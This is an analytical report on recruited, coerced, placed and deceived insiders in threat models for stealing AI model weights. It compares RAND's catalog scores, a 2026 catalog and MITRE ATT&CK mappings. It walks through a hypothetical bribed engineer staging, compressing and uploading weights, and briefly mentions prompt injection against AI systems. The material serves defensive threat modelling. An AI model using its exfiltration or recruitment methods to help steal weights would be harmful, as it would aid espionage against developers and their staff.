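# Recruited, coerced and malicious insiders in threat models for AI model weights

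## What intrusion taxonomies, weight-theft catalogs and counterintelligence each describe

In security work, an insider is a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, buildings or information, such as an employee, a contractor or a vendor's technician. Companies that develop large AI models have a particular reason to worry about insiders, because some of their staff can read the model weights, which are among the most valuable things these companies own. An outsider who wants the weights can break into the network, but can also pay, threaten or trick someone who already has access, or get an accomplice hired. The professions that deal with network intrusion are mostly separate from those that deal with human betrayal, and each uses its own terms. A developer who wants to defend against both has to reconcile those terms.

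### Why one copy of the weights is enough

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds to any input. RAND (2024), the American policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also gave an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for running a trained model. Developers have long since replaced both models, but a thief who copies a model's weights still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, but RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

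Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to reveal the theft. The developer cannot recall the copy, and the filters and monitoring on its own service don't cover a model running on someone else's machines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a stolen weight file as immediately usable, since the thief can run the model or train it further without doing any research first. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

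The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which favors the defender. A researcher can leave with a clever training method memorized, but a weight file has to be moved, which takes time and bandwidth that someone might notice. RAND also observed that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to all of them. So perhaps only a small part of the staff could take all the weights at once, but others are also worth approaching, because a colleague with a badge or a password can help a thief get closer.

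A threat model describes in writing who might attack something, what resources they could use and which routes are open to them. Security teams use it to decide which defenses to pay for. RAND also had policymakers in mind. Several AI developers have published policies that tie a model's capabilities to the safeguards it must have, and outsiders can judge these promises only if they have some idea of how much security a given set of measures provides. Insiders belong in a threat model, since concern about them was one of the points on which the experts RAND consulted came to agree.

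### What each field counts

The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American association, found no uniform vocabulary for the types of insider threat when it wrote *Categories of Insider Threats*. The lack of shared terms is a bigger problem when insider specialists talk to network defenders. The easiest way to distinguish the fields is by what each one counts.

ATT&CK, the standard taxonomy of network intrusions, is a public knowledge base that the American research organization MITRE began in 2013. Its basic unit is the technique, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the method an attacker uses to reach a goal, called a tactic. A procedure is a specific implementation of a technique, and ATT&CK records procedures from real attacks. For an intruder who wants login credentials, the tactic is credential access. Dumping credentials from the operating system is a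 technique, and dumping them from one particular place, such as the secrets that Windows keeps for its Local Security Authority, is a sub-technique. Using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into the Windows process that handles logins, then scraping credentials from its memory, is a procedure. In October, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the Enterprise matrix, which covers company networks and cloud services, had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

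MITRE started ATT&CK to improve the detection of attackers who were already inside a Windows network, and ATT&CK still draws mainly on public incident reports and threat intelligence. For both reasons, it is biased toward actions that leave traces on computers, which a bribe agreed in person does not.

A weight-theft catalog starts from the asset to be protected and lists attack vectors, each a distinct way of advancing toward it. RAND's 2024 list, the main catalog of this kind, has 38 vectors, including bribery and extortion as well as software exploits. A vector need not be a complete theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the list to cover the research ideas behind AI models, stress that a real campaign will typically chain several vectors. For example, a bribe might buy only a password, which a hacker then uses. RAND's researchers drew on ATT&CK but decided against organizing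 their list by it, partly to spare readers outside cybersecurity the extra terminology. That was reasonable for their audience, but a security team that organizes its detection tools by ATT&CK technique has to match RAND's vectors to those techniques itself.

Insider-threat researchers collect and count cases, asking who did it, why, and with whose help. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders in its collection, or 14 percent, which implies a total of roughly 1,100. That is a share of people who did harm and whose cases reached the researchers. A collection of offenders cannot supply the base rate, which is the share of an entire workforce that is recruited. Without at least a rough base rate, nobody can tell how much to make of a warning sign,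 meaning an observable fact or behavior that supposedly raises the chance that an employee is working for someone else.

Until May 2023, Britain's NPSA, the government's technical authority on personnel security, defined an insider as someone who exploits their access or intends to. Its definition now covers anyone who has, or used to have, authorized access or knowledge, and *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gives a similar one. This neutral definition is better for a threat model because it lets a company list its insiders without accusing anyone. For weights, people with current access matter most, because a former employee cannot reproduce terabytes of data from memory.

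Counterintelligence finds and frustrates hostile intelligence services and the agents they run, which are its units of analysis. Among other things, it tries to stop human intelligence, which is obtaining information or access by influencing people through persuasion, payment, deception or threats. An insider-threat researcher usually starts with an employee who took something, while a counterintelligence officer can start earlier, by asking whom a foreign service would approach to get it. New Zealand's Security Intelligence Service warns in *Secure your team* that foreign states increasingly target insiders and try to convince or manipulate them into sharing protected information, but the guidance gives no figures for the trend.

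### Grading attackers and defenses

The catalogs also need a measure of attacker strength. RAND defined five grades of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint unchanged. Each grade describes an operation by its staff, time, budget and starting position.

| Grade | Staff and time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
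| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | 100 people in varied professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
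| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 covers the handful of top-priority operations run by the most capable states.

Security levels SL1 to SL5 rate the defense, and each level is meant to stop the attacker grade with the same number. The claims are less confident at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates or insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

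RAND put insiders in OC3 beside criminal hacking groups because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledged that the measures only partly overlap. The insider in that definition has few resources. OC4 and OC5 teams include specialists in human intelligence, and an employee whom such a team recruits has their own access plus the team's money, tools and patience. The OC level describes the whole operation, so a company that reaches SL3 has a defense suited to insiders who act without a state's help, but not necessarily to those a state recruits.

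### Five people and one set of log entries

A hypothetical engineer maintains the software that serves a company's model to customers, and her job gives her read access to the stored weights. One evening she logs in with her own account and security key, copies a set of weights to a test machine, compresses the copy and splits it into pieces. Over the next few nights she uploads the pieces to a cloud storage account outside the company. The logs record a valid login, a permitted read, a compression job and a series of uploads.

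An insider may be self-motivated, meaning she steals or sabotages without an outside party directing her. For example, she may plan to start a rival firm.

A recruited employee is one who began working for an outside party after joining. For example, a consultancy might pay an employee for a year to answer questions about the industry, then start making requests instead. She is a recruited employee even if she believes the client is an investment fund when it is really an intelligence service.

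An employee may also be coerced, for example by a caller who recites her parents' address. Strictly speaking, she is also a recruited employee because she works for an outside party, but she acts because of a threat rather than a reward. She may badly want a way out, and she might come forward if the company offers one.

She may have been a placed candidate, someone who already worked for the outside party when she applied. If so, her references, interviews and two years of good work were all preparation for this week.

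Finally, she may have been deceived. A message that appeared to come from her manager asked her to send the weights to an outside testing partner, but the storage account she was given belongs to the thief. She thinks she is doing her job, whereas the recruited engineer with the consultancy knows she is doing something for someone other than her employer.

These five kinds match the New Zealand service's categories of self-initiated, incentivised, coerced, seeded and naive insiders fairly well. The seeded category is the loosest match, because the service defines a seeded insider as someone who joins in order to exploit their access, but its example also includes a state that co-opts a person already inside, which is recruitment. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) divides people who spy on governments into volunteers, those recruited in place and those dispatched.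 A volunteer starts out self-motivated and becomes a recruited employee once an outside party accepts the offer and gives directions. Careless staff, who have no outside party behind them and no wish to steal, fall outside the five kinds, although their mistakes can make a theft easier.

The same evening could also be innocent, if the testing partner is real and the manager did make the request. MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators* makes a similar comparison. It reports interviews with over 150 employees who had carried out a task on a live corporate network, either taking data maliciously for a competitor or sending material legitimately to a customer. The study identified 13 techniques for getting data out and 76 for evading notice, and found that other staff commonly used some of these techniques every day for legitimate work. Because the thefts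 were assigned tasks, the study is weak evidence of how a frightened or well-paid person behaves, but better evidence that malicious and legitimate actions overlap.

Network defenders also face this problem. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) applies its title term to ATT&CK techniques whose observable traces are insufficient to determine intent. It proposes adding context, such as threat intelligence about the company's sector, what else happened before and after, and who acted, on what, when and where. This could well help in the engineer's case, since uploads at an odd hour to an account that no colleague has ever used look different from a routine delivery. But "who" here means the account and its privileges, so a defender who establishes that the upload was a theft still doesn't know whether the engineer was angry, bribed, frightened, planted or fooled.

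The remedies for these cases have little in common. Screening applicants might expose a planted candidate, but it can't help with an employee who is threatened three years later. Punishing a deceived engineer as if she had been careless can backfire. MITRE's *Our Approach* calls such people "outsmarted insiders" and warns that staff treated this way may feel helpless and give up on vigilance.

A threat model that includes people must therefore cover both actions and actors, and it is easiest to build in a fixed order. The security team first maps each human entry in the weight-theft catalog onto ATT&CK, which shows which steps network monitoring will miss. It fills those gaps from collections of insider techniques and models of how employees come to steal. Next it considers who approaches engineers and how, who applies for jobs under false pretenses, who is vulnerable to coercion, and how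 useful each warning sign is. Because some insiders will get past these defenses, the team then limits what one person can take. Finally, it tests the model against actual thefts and revises it wherever a real thief would have found a route it omits.

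## Reading the human entries in the weight-theft catalogs

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The last category, human intelligence, has five entries: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organizational leverage attacks, and organizationally approved access. The first three work through individual people and the other two through the company itself. Each entry also has scores, and anyone who copies them into a threat model needs to know what they measure.

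### The five entries

According to RAND, human operations often start with a search for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential. The attacker then meets one of them at a conference, socially or online, often using a false identity and offering an attractive business or academic proposal.

"Bribes and cooperation" covers payment, favors, and help from people who already have an agenda, such as a disgruntled employee who wants revenge. The employee may not realize that anything is wrong, as in RAND's example of an offer of money to try out a new demo product. The real cases RAND cites show a range of motives. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and her recruiters used her opposition to US policy toward Central America. Robert Hanssen of the FBI claimed to have spied purely for money, although people who knew him suggested other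 motives. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors for sending military information to China in exchange for bribes.

Extortion replaces the reward with a threat of physical, legal or financial harm to the employee or to their friends and family. A state can put people in jail, but RAND notes that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. Attackers also create leverage by persuading an employee to do something small, such as copying one file, then revealing that it was a serious offense and threatening to report it. A case can therefore begin as bribery and end as extortion, and a threat model with separate rows for the two should allow for this. The examples are accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China threatens exiles around the world. The reports about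 China show that a state can threaten people outside its borders, but not that it does so to steal from their employers.

Candidate placement means employing and training people before they apply, so that they become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. It costs more than approaching existing staff, but RAND thinks it can secure more reliable and extensive access. Many employers select on similar criteria, so a state can prepare agents long before it chooses a target company. RAND's examples are Marcus Klingberg, who passed Israeli research on chemical and biological weapons to the Soviet Union; Kim Philby, whom RAND places in Britain's MI5 although he served in MI6; and Hanjuan Jin. Jin is a doubtful example because RAND says only that she was a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China, which could equally describe someone recruited after joining.

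In an organizational leverage attack, the outside party gains a hold over the company. An investment or a grant may look innocent and later give the investor the means to demand access. The company may never notice. For example, an investor might encourage the company to partner with another institution, which then gets legitimate access because the company starts using that institution's software. RAND cites the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used its legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets.

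With organizationally approved access, by contrast, some or all of the company's executives know about the access and cooperate, perhaps for payment. The example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI could use with a court's authorization around the year 2000. It fits poorly, since a court order is not a payment, but most of RAND's analysis leaves out such cases because it mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret. RAND does warn that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. A security team that reports to the cooperating executives can do little about this kind of access, so the board or someone outside the company has to be responsible for addressing it.

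None of these ten examples involves an AI company. Most concern espionage against governments, and several are accusations. They are good evidence that the methods exist and that states use them, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone tries them on AI engineers.

### Recruiters can lie about who they are

RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for or what they want. People without experience of intelligence work tend to imagine that the recruiter must ask an employee to betray the company, and that a loyal employee will refuse and report it. But an employee who reports the approach may be able to describe only the false identity and purpose the recruiter gave.

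The recruiter can also choose a story that fits what the employee already believes. For example, the recruiter can talk about transparency to an engineer who thinks the company should be more open, or propose a scheme that supposedly slows AI progress to one who thinks it is too fast. If the engineer has argued for either position in public, the recruiter can easily tell which story to use.

This makes recruitment safer for the attacker and more likely to work. It also means that a threat model should cover more than the few employees who would knowingly work for a hostile intelligence service. More employees might help a journalist, a campaign group or a start-up founder, and an intelligence officer can pretend to be any of these. An employee who confesses everything may therefore still name the wrong client, so a company cannot work out the attacker's grade from the employee's account alone.

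### What a score measures

Nevo and colleagues scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker grades. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The table gives the scores for the human-intelligence entries, with social engineering added for comparison.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
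| Social engineering (listed under compromised credentials) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

All five human-intelligence entries score 5 for OC5, which covers top-priority state operations. Running unauthorized code is the only other category in which every entry scores 5 for OC5. The experts therefore thought that such operations could get in through people about as reliably as through software flaws.

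RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if other steps remain. A score of 4 for bribery therefore means a 60 to 80 percent chance that the bribe provides such help, not that the attacker gets the weights. Suppose a theft requires a bribe and two further steps, and each works 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole theft then works about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

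The scores also assume an average technology company with defenses equivalent to SL1, where the only personnel measure is basic security training for new staff. A company with a working insider-threat program, which RAND's benchmarks first include at SL3, should face lower odds, but the table has no scores for a better-defended target.

The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. This may explain why extortion scores only 1 for OC1 and OC2, even though RAND writes that even minor criminals can threaten someone effectively. Perhaps the experts thought that amateurs could make the threat but would rarely dare to, or would rarely get anything useful from it. RAND doesn't say which, and the two explanations would call for different defenses.

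RAND also used these scores to help decide which defenses to recommend at each security level. A measure against a vector generally belongs in the lowest level whose matching attacker grade scores above 1. By that rule, defenses against bribery, extortion and approved access start at SL3, and those against placed candidates and organizational leverage start at SL4. The last two are among nine vectors in the table that score 1 for every grade up to OC3 and above 1 at a higher grade (the accompanying text counts eight). A developer that stops at SL3 may therefore have few defenses designed to catch a placed candidate.

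### Who supplied the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Twelve were security specialists from government or industry, four were independent AI experts, and only two specialized in insider threats. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. The score for bribery may therefore reflect far fewer than 32 opinions.

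The experts gave estimates, then responded to draft scores, then discussed them in workshops. Some offered ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average. RAND disregarded an opinion only when known cases contradicted it, for example if an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out several times.

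The experts' opinions varied widely on human intelligence, physical access, supply chains and unusual ways into networks, but little on ordinary hacking. Across the whole list, they also agreed more about attackers up to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. This suggests that, for the human entries, the low scores for amateurs are more reliable than the high scores for states, but each cell gives only one number, which doesn't show how far apart the experts were.

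The scores could also be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Bribery and placement leave even less for outside investigators to find than hacking does, so public cases probably understate them too. A reviewer can reasonably use a 4 as a reason to plan for an attack, but should not treat 70 percent as a measured value in a budget calculation.

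### Human threats in other parts of the list

Social engineering, or tricking employees into helping an attacker, appears under compromised credentials. For OC2 it scores 4 (a 60 to 80 percent chance), against 1 (20 percent or less) for bribery. Similar deceptions can fall into either category. Persuading an engineer by email to install a fake update is social engineering, but RAND's description puts paying her to test the same program as a "demo product" under bribes. It is safer to give deceived employees their own row in a threat model and start from the higher score. RAND also marked social engineering as an attack that could change very rapidly, which is a reason to distrust any 2024 score for it.

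Vendors' workers are insiders too, but vendors with access to information appear under supply-chain attacks, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. One example there, which looks much like candidate placement, is a Yahoo News report cited by RAND that the operation behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz plant. Similarly, the physical-access category includes attackers who posed as overnight janitors and installed devices that record typing at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. A developer that screened only its own recruits would miss both.

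The self-motivated insider, who has no recruiter, doesn't have an entry. Nevo and colleagues treat this person mainly as a type of attacker within OC3, so the relevant scores are those in the OC3 column, such as the 5 for expanding illegitimate access and the 3 for finding less secure copies of sensitive data. But OC3 also includes professional hacking groups, and according to the explanation of the scores, each one represents the most capable attacker in the grade, though a note under the table refers instead to an arbitrary attacker. The 4 for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws surely describes a hacking group rather than an angry researcher.

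Even the right column would omit the simplest theft, in which an authorized person takes the weights for their own reasons. The hypothetical engineer in the previous section already had permission to read the weights, so she faced no barrier until she sent the copy out. A threat model needs a separate row for this case, with a probability drawn from a source other than RAND's table.

### What happens when attackers try again

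Each score applies to a single operation. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations of the same grade are likely. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts.

Bribery by an OC3 group scores 4, which means at least a 60 percent chance of success. At 60 percent, three independent attempts would all fail 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so at least one would succeed about 94 percent of the time.

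A score of 1 is much harder to interpret, because its band runs from 0 to 20 percent. Over ten independent attempts, a 1 percent chance of success per attempt becomes about a 10 percent chance of at least one success, 5 percent becomes about 40 percent, and 20 percent becomes about 89 percent, while an impossible attack stays at 0. This matters most for attacks that are easy to repeat. If several groups each send a company many false applicants, the score of 1 for candidate placement at OC3 gives little assurance that all of them will fail.

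Attempts on the same company are probably not independent. They face the same training, pay, morale and controls, so a failure is evidence that the next attempt will also fail. If half of all companies are careful and a bribe works there 30 percent of the time, and the other half are careless and it works there 90 percent of the time, the average is 60 percent. Three attempts would then succeed at least once in about 66 percent of the careful companies and 99.9 percent of the careless ones. That averages to 83 percent, compared with 94 percent if the attempts were independent. If each company either always yields or never does, three attempts are no better than one, and the chance of success stays at 60 percent.

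Recruitment attempts also affect each other. An employee who reports one can put colleagues on guard, which makes the next attempt less likely to succeed. But a recruiter who is refused may use what they learned to return with a better story or target. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Finally, an attempt in this calculation is a whole operation, not one conversation. An OC4 operation has 100 people and a year, and would presumably approach other employees if the first refused. Its score of 4 for bribery already includes those approaches, so a reviewer who counts every suspicious message as a new attempt at 60 percent will overstate the risk.

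### Why the 2026 catalog has different human entries

The catalog that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026 covers algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories, including seven in human intelligence.

| Human-intelligence entry | Weights, 2024 | Insights, 2026 | Who it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
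| Bribes and cooperation | Listed | Listed | Recruited employee, sometimes deceived |
| Extortion | Listed | Listed | Coerced employee |
| Seduction | No separate entry | Listed | Recruited or deceived employee |
| Candidate placement | Listed | Listed | Placed candidate |
| Organizational leverage attacks | Listed | Listed | The company itself |
| Organizationally approved access | Listed | Not listed | Cooperating executives |
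| Risks from former employees | No separate entry | Listed | Someone who has left |
| Elicitation of insights | No separate entry | Listed | Deceived employee |

Elicitation is drawing information out of someone through a conversation that seems innocent. The target may not know that anyone is collecting information, or that a particular technical detail is secret. Seduction means starting a romantic or sexual relationship to get information, often over a long period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are exposed to seduction because their community is small and sociable. They don't mark it as new, although it was only mentioned indirectly in the 2024 report's introduction to human intelligence and had no entry or score.

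The "former employees" entry is included because people take knowledge with them when they leave. Its example, however, is a Chinese national who, according to a US indictment, uploaded a technology company's proprietary files while he still had access, then left to start a company. For weights, the entry is mainly a reason to monitor employees in the weeks before they leave.

Executives may still be able to sell approved access even if a catalog has no entry for it. The 2026 security levels build on the 2024 levels rather than replacing them, so a threat model for weights should keep the entry.

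The second catalog's scores are based on the answers of 20 new experts, three of them in human-intelligence attacks. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, the other ten took part remotely in their own time, and eight gave follow-up interviews. The experts answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. Human intelligence was consistently the workshop participants' top concern.

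The experts also rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible at every grade from OC1 to OC5, which seems to conflict with the 1s that amateurs received in 2024. The second catalog includes easier attacks, which partly explains the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name social engineering and risks from former employees among the vectors feasible even for OC1, but not bribery or extortion. A row-by-row comparison is impossible because the appendix they cite for the full scores covers compartmentalizing information and contains no scores.

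The main reason is the size of what the attacker wants. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact. The workshop participants said that even an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thousand-word explanation takes up about six kilobytes as plain text. One terabyte, the low end for the weights of a leading model, is more than 150 million times as much, and uploading it at a steady 100 megabits per second would take over 22 hours. A person can't pass on that much data in conversation, so the thief has to move a file and may be noticed.

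Conversation still matters for weights because small pieces of information can help someone steal them. An engineer can reveal in one sentence who holds access rights, where a forgotten copy is stored or how the approval process works. RAND similarly argues that side-channel attacks, which read faint signals such as a machine's power use, are probably too slow to leak the weights but can leak the key that decrypts them. Elicitation, seduction and former employees therefore belong in a threat model for weights as ways to prepare a theft, even though they cannot complete one.

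### Human entries in work toward SL5

Several other groups are working on defenses against the strongest attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay calling for a US government program, reprints the five human entries of 2024 unchanged. It counts people among the most common threat vectors, from phishing and extortion to espionage. It also distinguishes protecting AI systems against insiders from protecting staff against outsiders, which is useful because an extorted engineer falls under both. The SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants and lists insider security as one of its four areas, alongside cyber, physical and supply-chain security.

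*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), now in its first version, defines SL5 as RAND does, by the attackers it should stop. RAND's experts gave OC5 attackers a 5 on every human entry, so a developer that claims to meet SL5 should be able to explain how it addresses each entry, including the two that target the company rather than its employees.

These works mostly agree about people, but they are not independent. Nevo led the 2024 report and co-wrote the 2026 catalog, and Thiergart and colleagues take the term SL5 from RAND. If the original five entries left out a route, the later works could easily have left it out too. One such omission is the self-motivated insider with valid access, which is a good reason to check the list against sources that started from actual cases.

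## Mapping the human entries onto enterprise ATT&CK

MITRE builds ATT&CK from reported intrusions, so it is a natural first check on RAND's list. A security team that already plans its monitoring around ATT&CK can also use the mapping to see which parts of a bribery or extortion operation it might notice.

### The current version

MITRE released ATT&CK v20, the current version as of late 2026, on October 13 and has since updated it to v20.1. 三村 (2026), in the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, lists additions including prompt injection (planting instructions in text that an AI system reads), data theft through AI agents, and the theft of app-specific passwords, which can get an attacker past multi-factor authentication. Neither the news report's summary nor MITRE's mentions a new technique for recruiting or coercing staff. MITRE's detailed changelog would show whether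 one was added.

The previous major release, v19 of April 28, 2026, matters more for the human entries. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes T1684, a technique created that month for influencing users to give access, approve changes or disclose sensitive information. It covers building trust over several channels, using recruiting processes to make a request look routine, and threatening repercussions if the user refuses, but it doesn't mention payment. The detection advice relies on computer events that closely follow a message, such as a password reset, a new access token or an approval at an odd hour.

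The same release also moved some older entries. MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment and put Social Engineering under Stealth, where someone looking for ways into a company might miss it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1684 Social Engineering* records that Impersonation, formerly T1656, is now T1684.001. A map made in 2025 may therefore contain outdated identifiers, so each map should state its ATT&CK version.

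### How the scope grew

ATT&CK came out of FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on a working part of its corporate network. According to Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, one team imitated known attackers while another hunted for them in telemetry, the records of activity that computers send to a monitoring system. The exercises assumed that the attacker had already broken in, so it did not matter whether they had used a software flaw or bribed an administrator. MITRE built the first model in September 2013 to organize these exercises, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

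Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK focuses on how "external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks." A bribery operation fits this description only in part, because external adversaries are paying an engineer inside the organization. A self-motivated insider does not fit it at all.

MITRE has since extended ATT&CK to cover some of what happens before an intrusion. In 2017 it published a companion model, PRE-ATT&CK, which had 15 tactics and 151 techniques by April 2018. In one entry, MITRE noted that personal information could supply material for blackmail, according to a copy of its data kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center. In October 2020, MITRE retired PRE-ATT&CK and moved its content into two new Enterprise tactics. A notice pointing to the new matrix replaced the blackmail text. MITRE's *PRE Matrix* now has 12 techniques under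 Reconnaissance and nine under Resource Development, all carried out outside the victim's environment.

Version 14 of ATT&CK, released in October 2023, added voice phishing, impersonation and financial theft, which MITRE called a minor scoping change. Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v14 released* (2023) quotes MITRE's Amy Robertson as saying that ATT&CK would cover more activities that are adjacent to network interactions but lead directly to them. Bribing an insider for a password seems to fit that description.

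### How to split an entry and assign techniques

The reviewer first splits each human entry into four stages: contact, persuasion or threat, the insider's act on a system, and removal of data. The reviewer then lists the actions in each stage, one per line, and records who performs each one. The actor matters because a single entry in RAND's list can cover both an outsider who logs in with a purchased password and an employee who logs in for a paying client, and the two leave different traces.

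The next step is to look for a technique that fits each action. Strom and colleagues distinguish techniques by their objective, how the attacker performs them, and how a defender can detect or prevent them, and a mapping can use the same criteria. An action is *mapped* if a technique describes it and the technique's defensive advice would still make sense. It is *partly mapped* if a technique resembles it but assumes a different actor, motive or trace. It is *unmapped* if no technique describes it.

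Strom and colleagues also advise mapping a procedure to a sub-technique if the evidence is specific enough and to the parent technique if it isn't, but never to both. For a hypothetical attack, this means choosing the details before mapping it. "She sends the files out" supports only the general exfiltration tactic, while "she uploads them to a cloud storage account" is specific enough for a sub-technique.

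### A bribed engineer, step by step

Suppose the engineer in the earlier example is a recruited insider. An intelligence officer posing as a consultant finds her online, pays her for harmless advice for several months, then offers her a large sum for the weights.

| Stage | Action | Closest technique in v20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Recruiter searches social media for people who maintain the serving software | Search Open Websites/Domains: Social Media (T1593.001) | Mapped |
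| Contact | Recruiter collects her name, job history and personal email address | Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589) | Mapped |
| Contact | Recruiter creates a profile for a consultant who doesn't exist | Establish Accounts: Social Media Accounts (T1585.001) | Mapped |
| Contact | Recruiter offers her paid consulting through a networking site | Phishing for Information: Spearphishing Service (T1598.001) | Partly mapped |
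| Persuasion | Recruiter pays for harmless answers and gains her trust | Social Engineering (T1684) | Partly mapped |
| Persuasion | Recruiter offers money for the weights, and she accepts | None | Unmapped |
| Act on a system | She logs in with her own account | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Partly mapped |
| Act on a system | She copies the weights to a test machine | Data Staged (T1074) | Mapped |
| Act on a system | She compresses the copy and splits it into pieces | Archive Collected Data (T1560), Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030) | Mapped |
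| Removal | She uploads the pieces to an outside storage account | Exfiltration Over Web Service: Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | Mapped |

Six of the ten actions are mapped to ATT&amp;CK. The company can't normally see the first three of these because they happen on other people's websites, and the other three happen over a few nights at the end of a months-long operation. The action that turned an employee with a side job into a thief is not mapped.

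Some of these choices are debatable. ATT&CK's separate Phishing technique, which has a sub-technique for messages sent through a third-party service (T1566.003), covers messages meant to give the attacker access to a system, typically through a malicious link or file. The consultant's message has neither. Phishing for Information is closer because it covers requests for information, though the first message may not ask for anything sensitive. Impersonation fits well if the recruiter claimed to work for a real firm she trusted, and less well if the firm was invented.

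Filing the bribe under Social Engineering would be misleading, even though paying someone is a way to influence them, because it would suggest that the technique's countermeasures address bribery. Its main mitigations are user training, auditing and stricter rules for account changes, and its detection advice is to look for a suspicious message followed quickly by a sensitive action. An offer made over dinner leaves no message on a company system, and the engineer might wait weeks before acting.

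Valid Accounts is only a partial match because it mainly covers attackers who obtain and abuse someone else's credentials. Strom and colleagues use it to illustrate why detection needs context, since legitimate users log in all the time and a login alone would rarely justify an alert. The engineer's login is even harder to judge because the engineer is using their own account.

Trusted Relationship (T1199) doesn't belong in this table because it covers access through an outside organization that the victim already trusts, such as an IT contractor, not the engineer's personal trust in the consultant.

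### The other human entries

The same procedure gives the following results for RAND's five human-intelligence entries. The removal column assumes that the data leaves over a network.

| Entry | Contact | Persuasion or threat | Act on a system | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Mostly mapped online, unmapped in person | Bribe unmapped | Partly mapped | Mapped |
| Extortion | Mostly mapped online, unmapped in person | Partly mapped | Partly mapped | Mapped |
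| Candidate placement | Partly mapped | Unmapped | Partly mapped | Mapped |
| Organizational leverage attacks | Partly mapped | Unmapped | Partly mapped | Mapped |
| Organizationally approved access | Unmapped | Unmapped | Partly mapped | Partly mapped |

Extortion maps onto ATT&CK slightly better than bribery does, because the Social Engineering technique includes threats of repercussions. However, MITRE presents these threats as a way to create urgency. A typical example would be a message saying that the user's account will close today. A threat against an engineer's family is far more serious, and she may comply with it for months.

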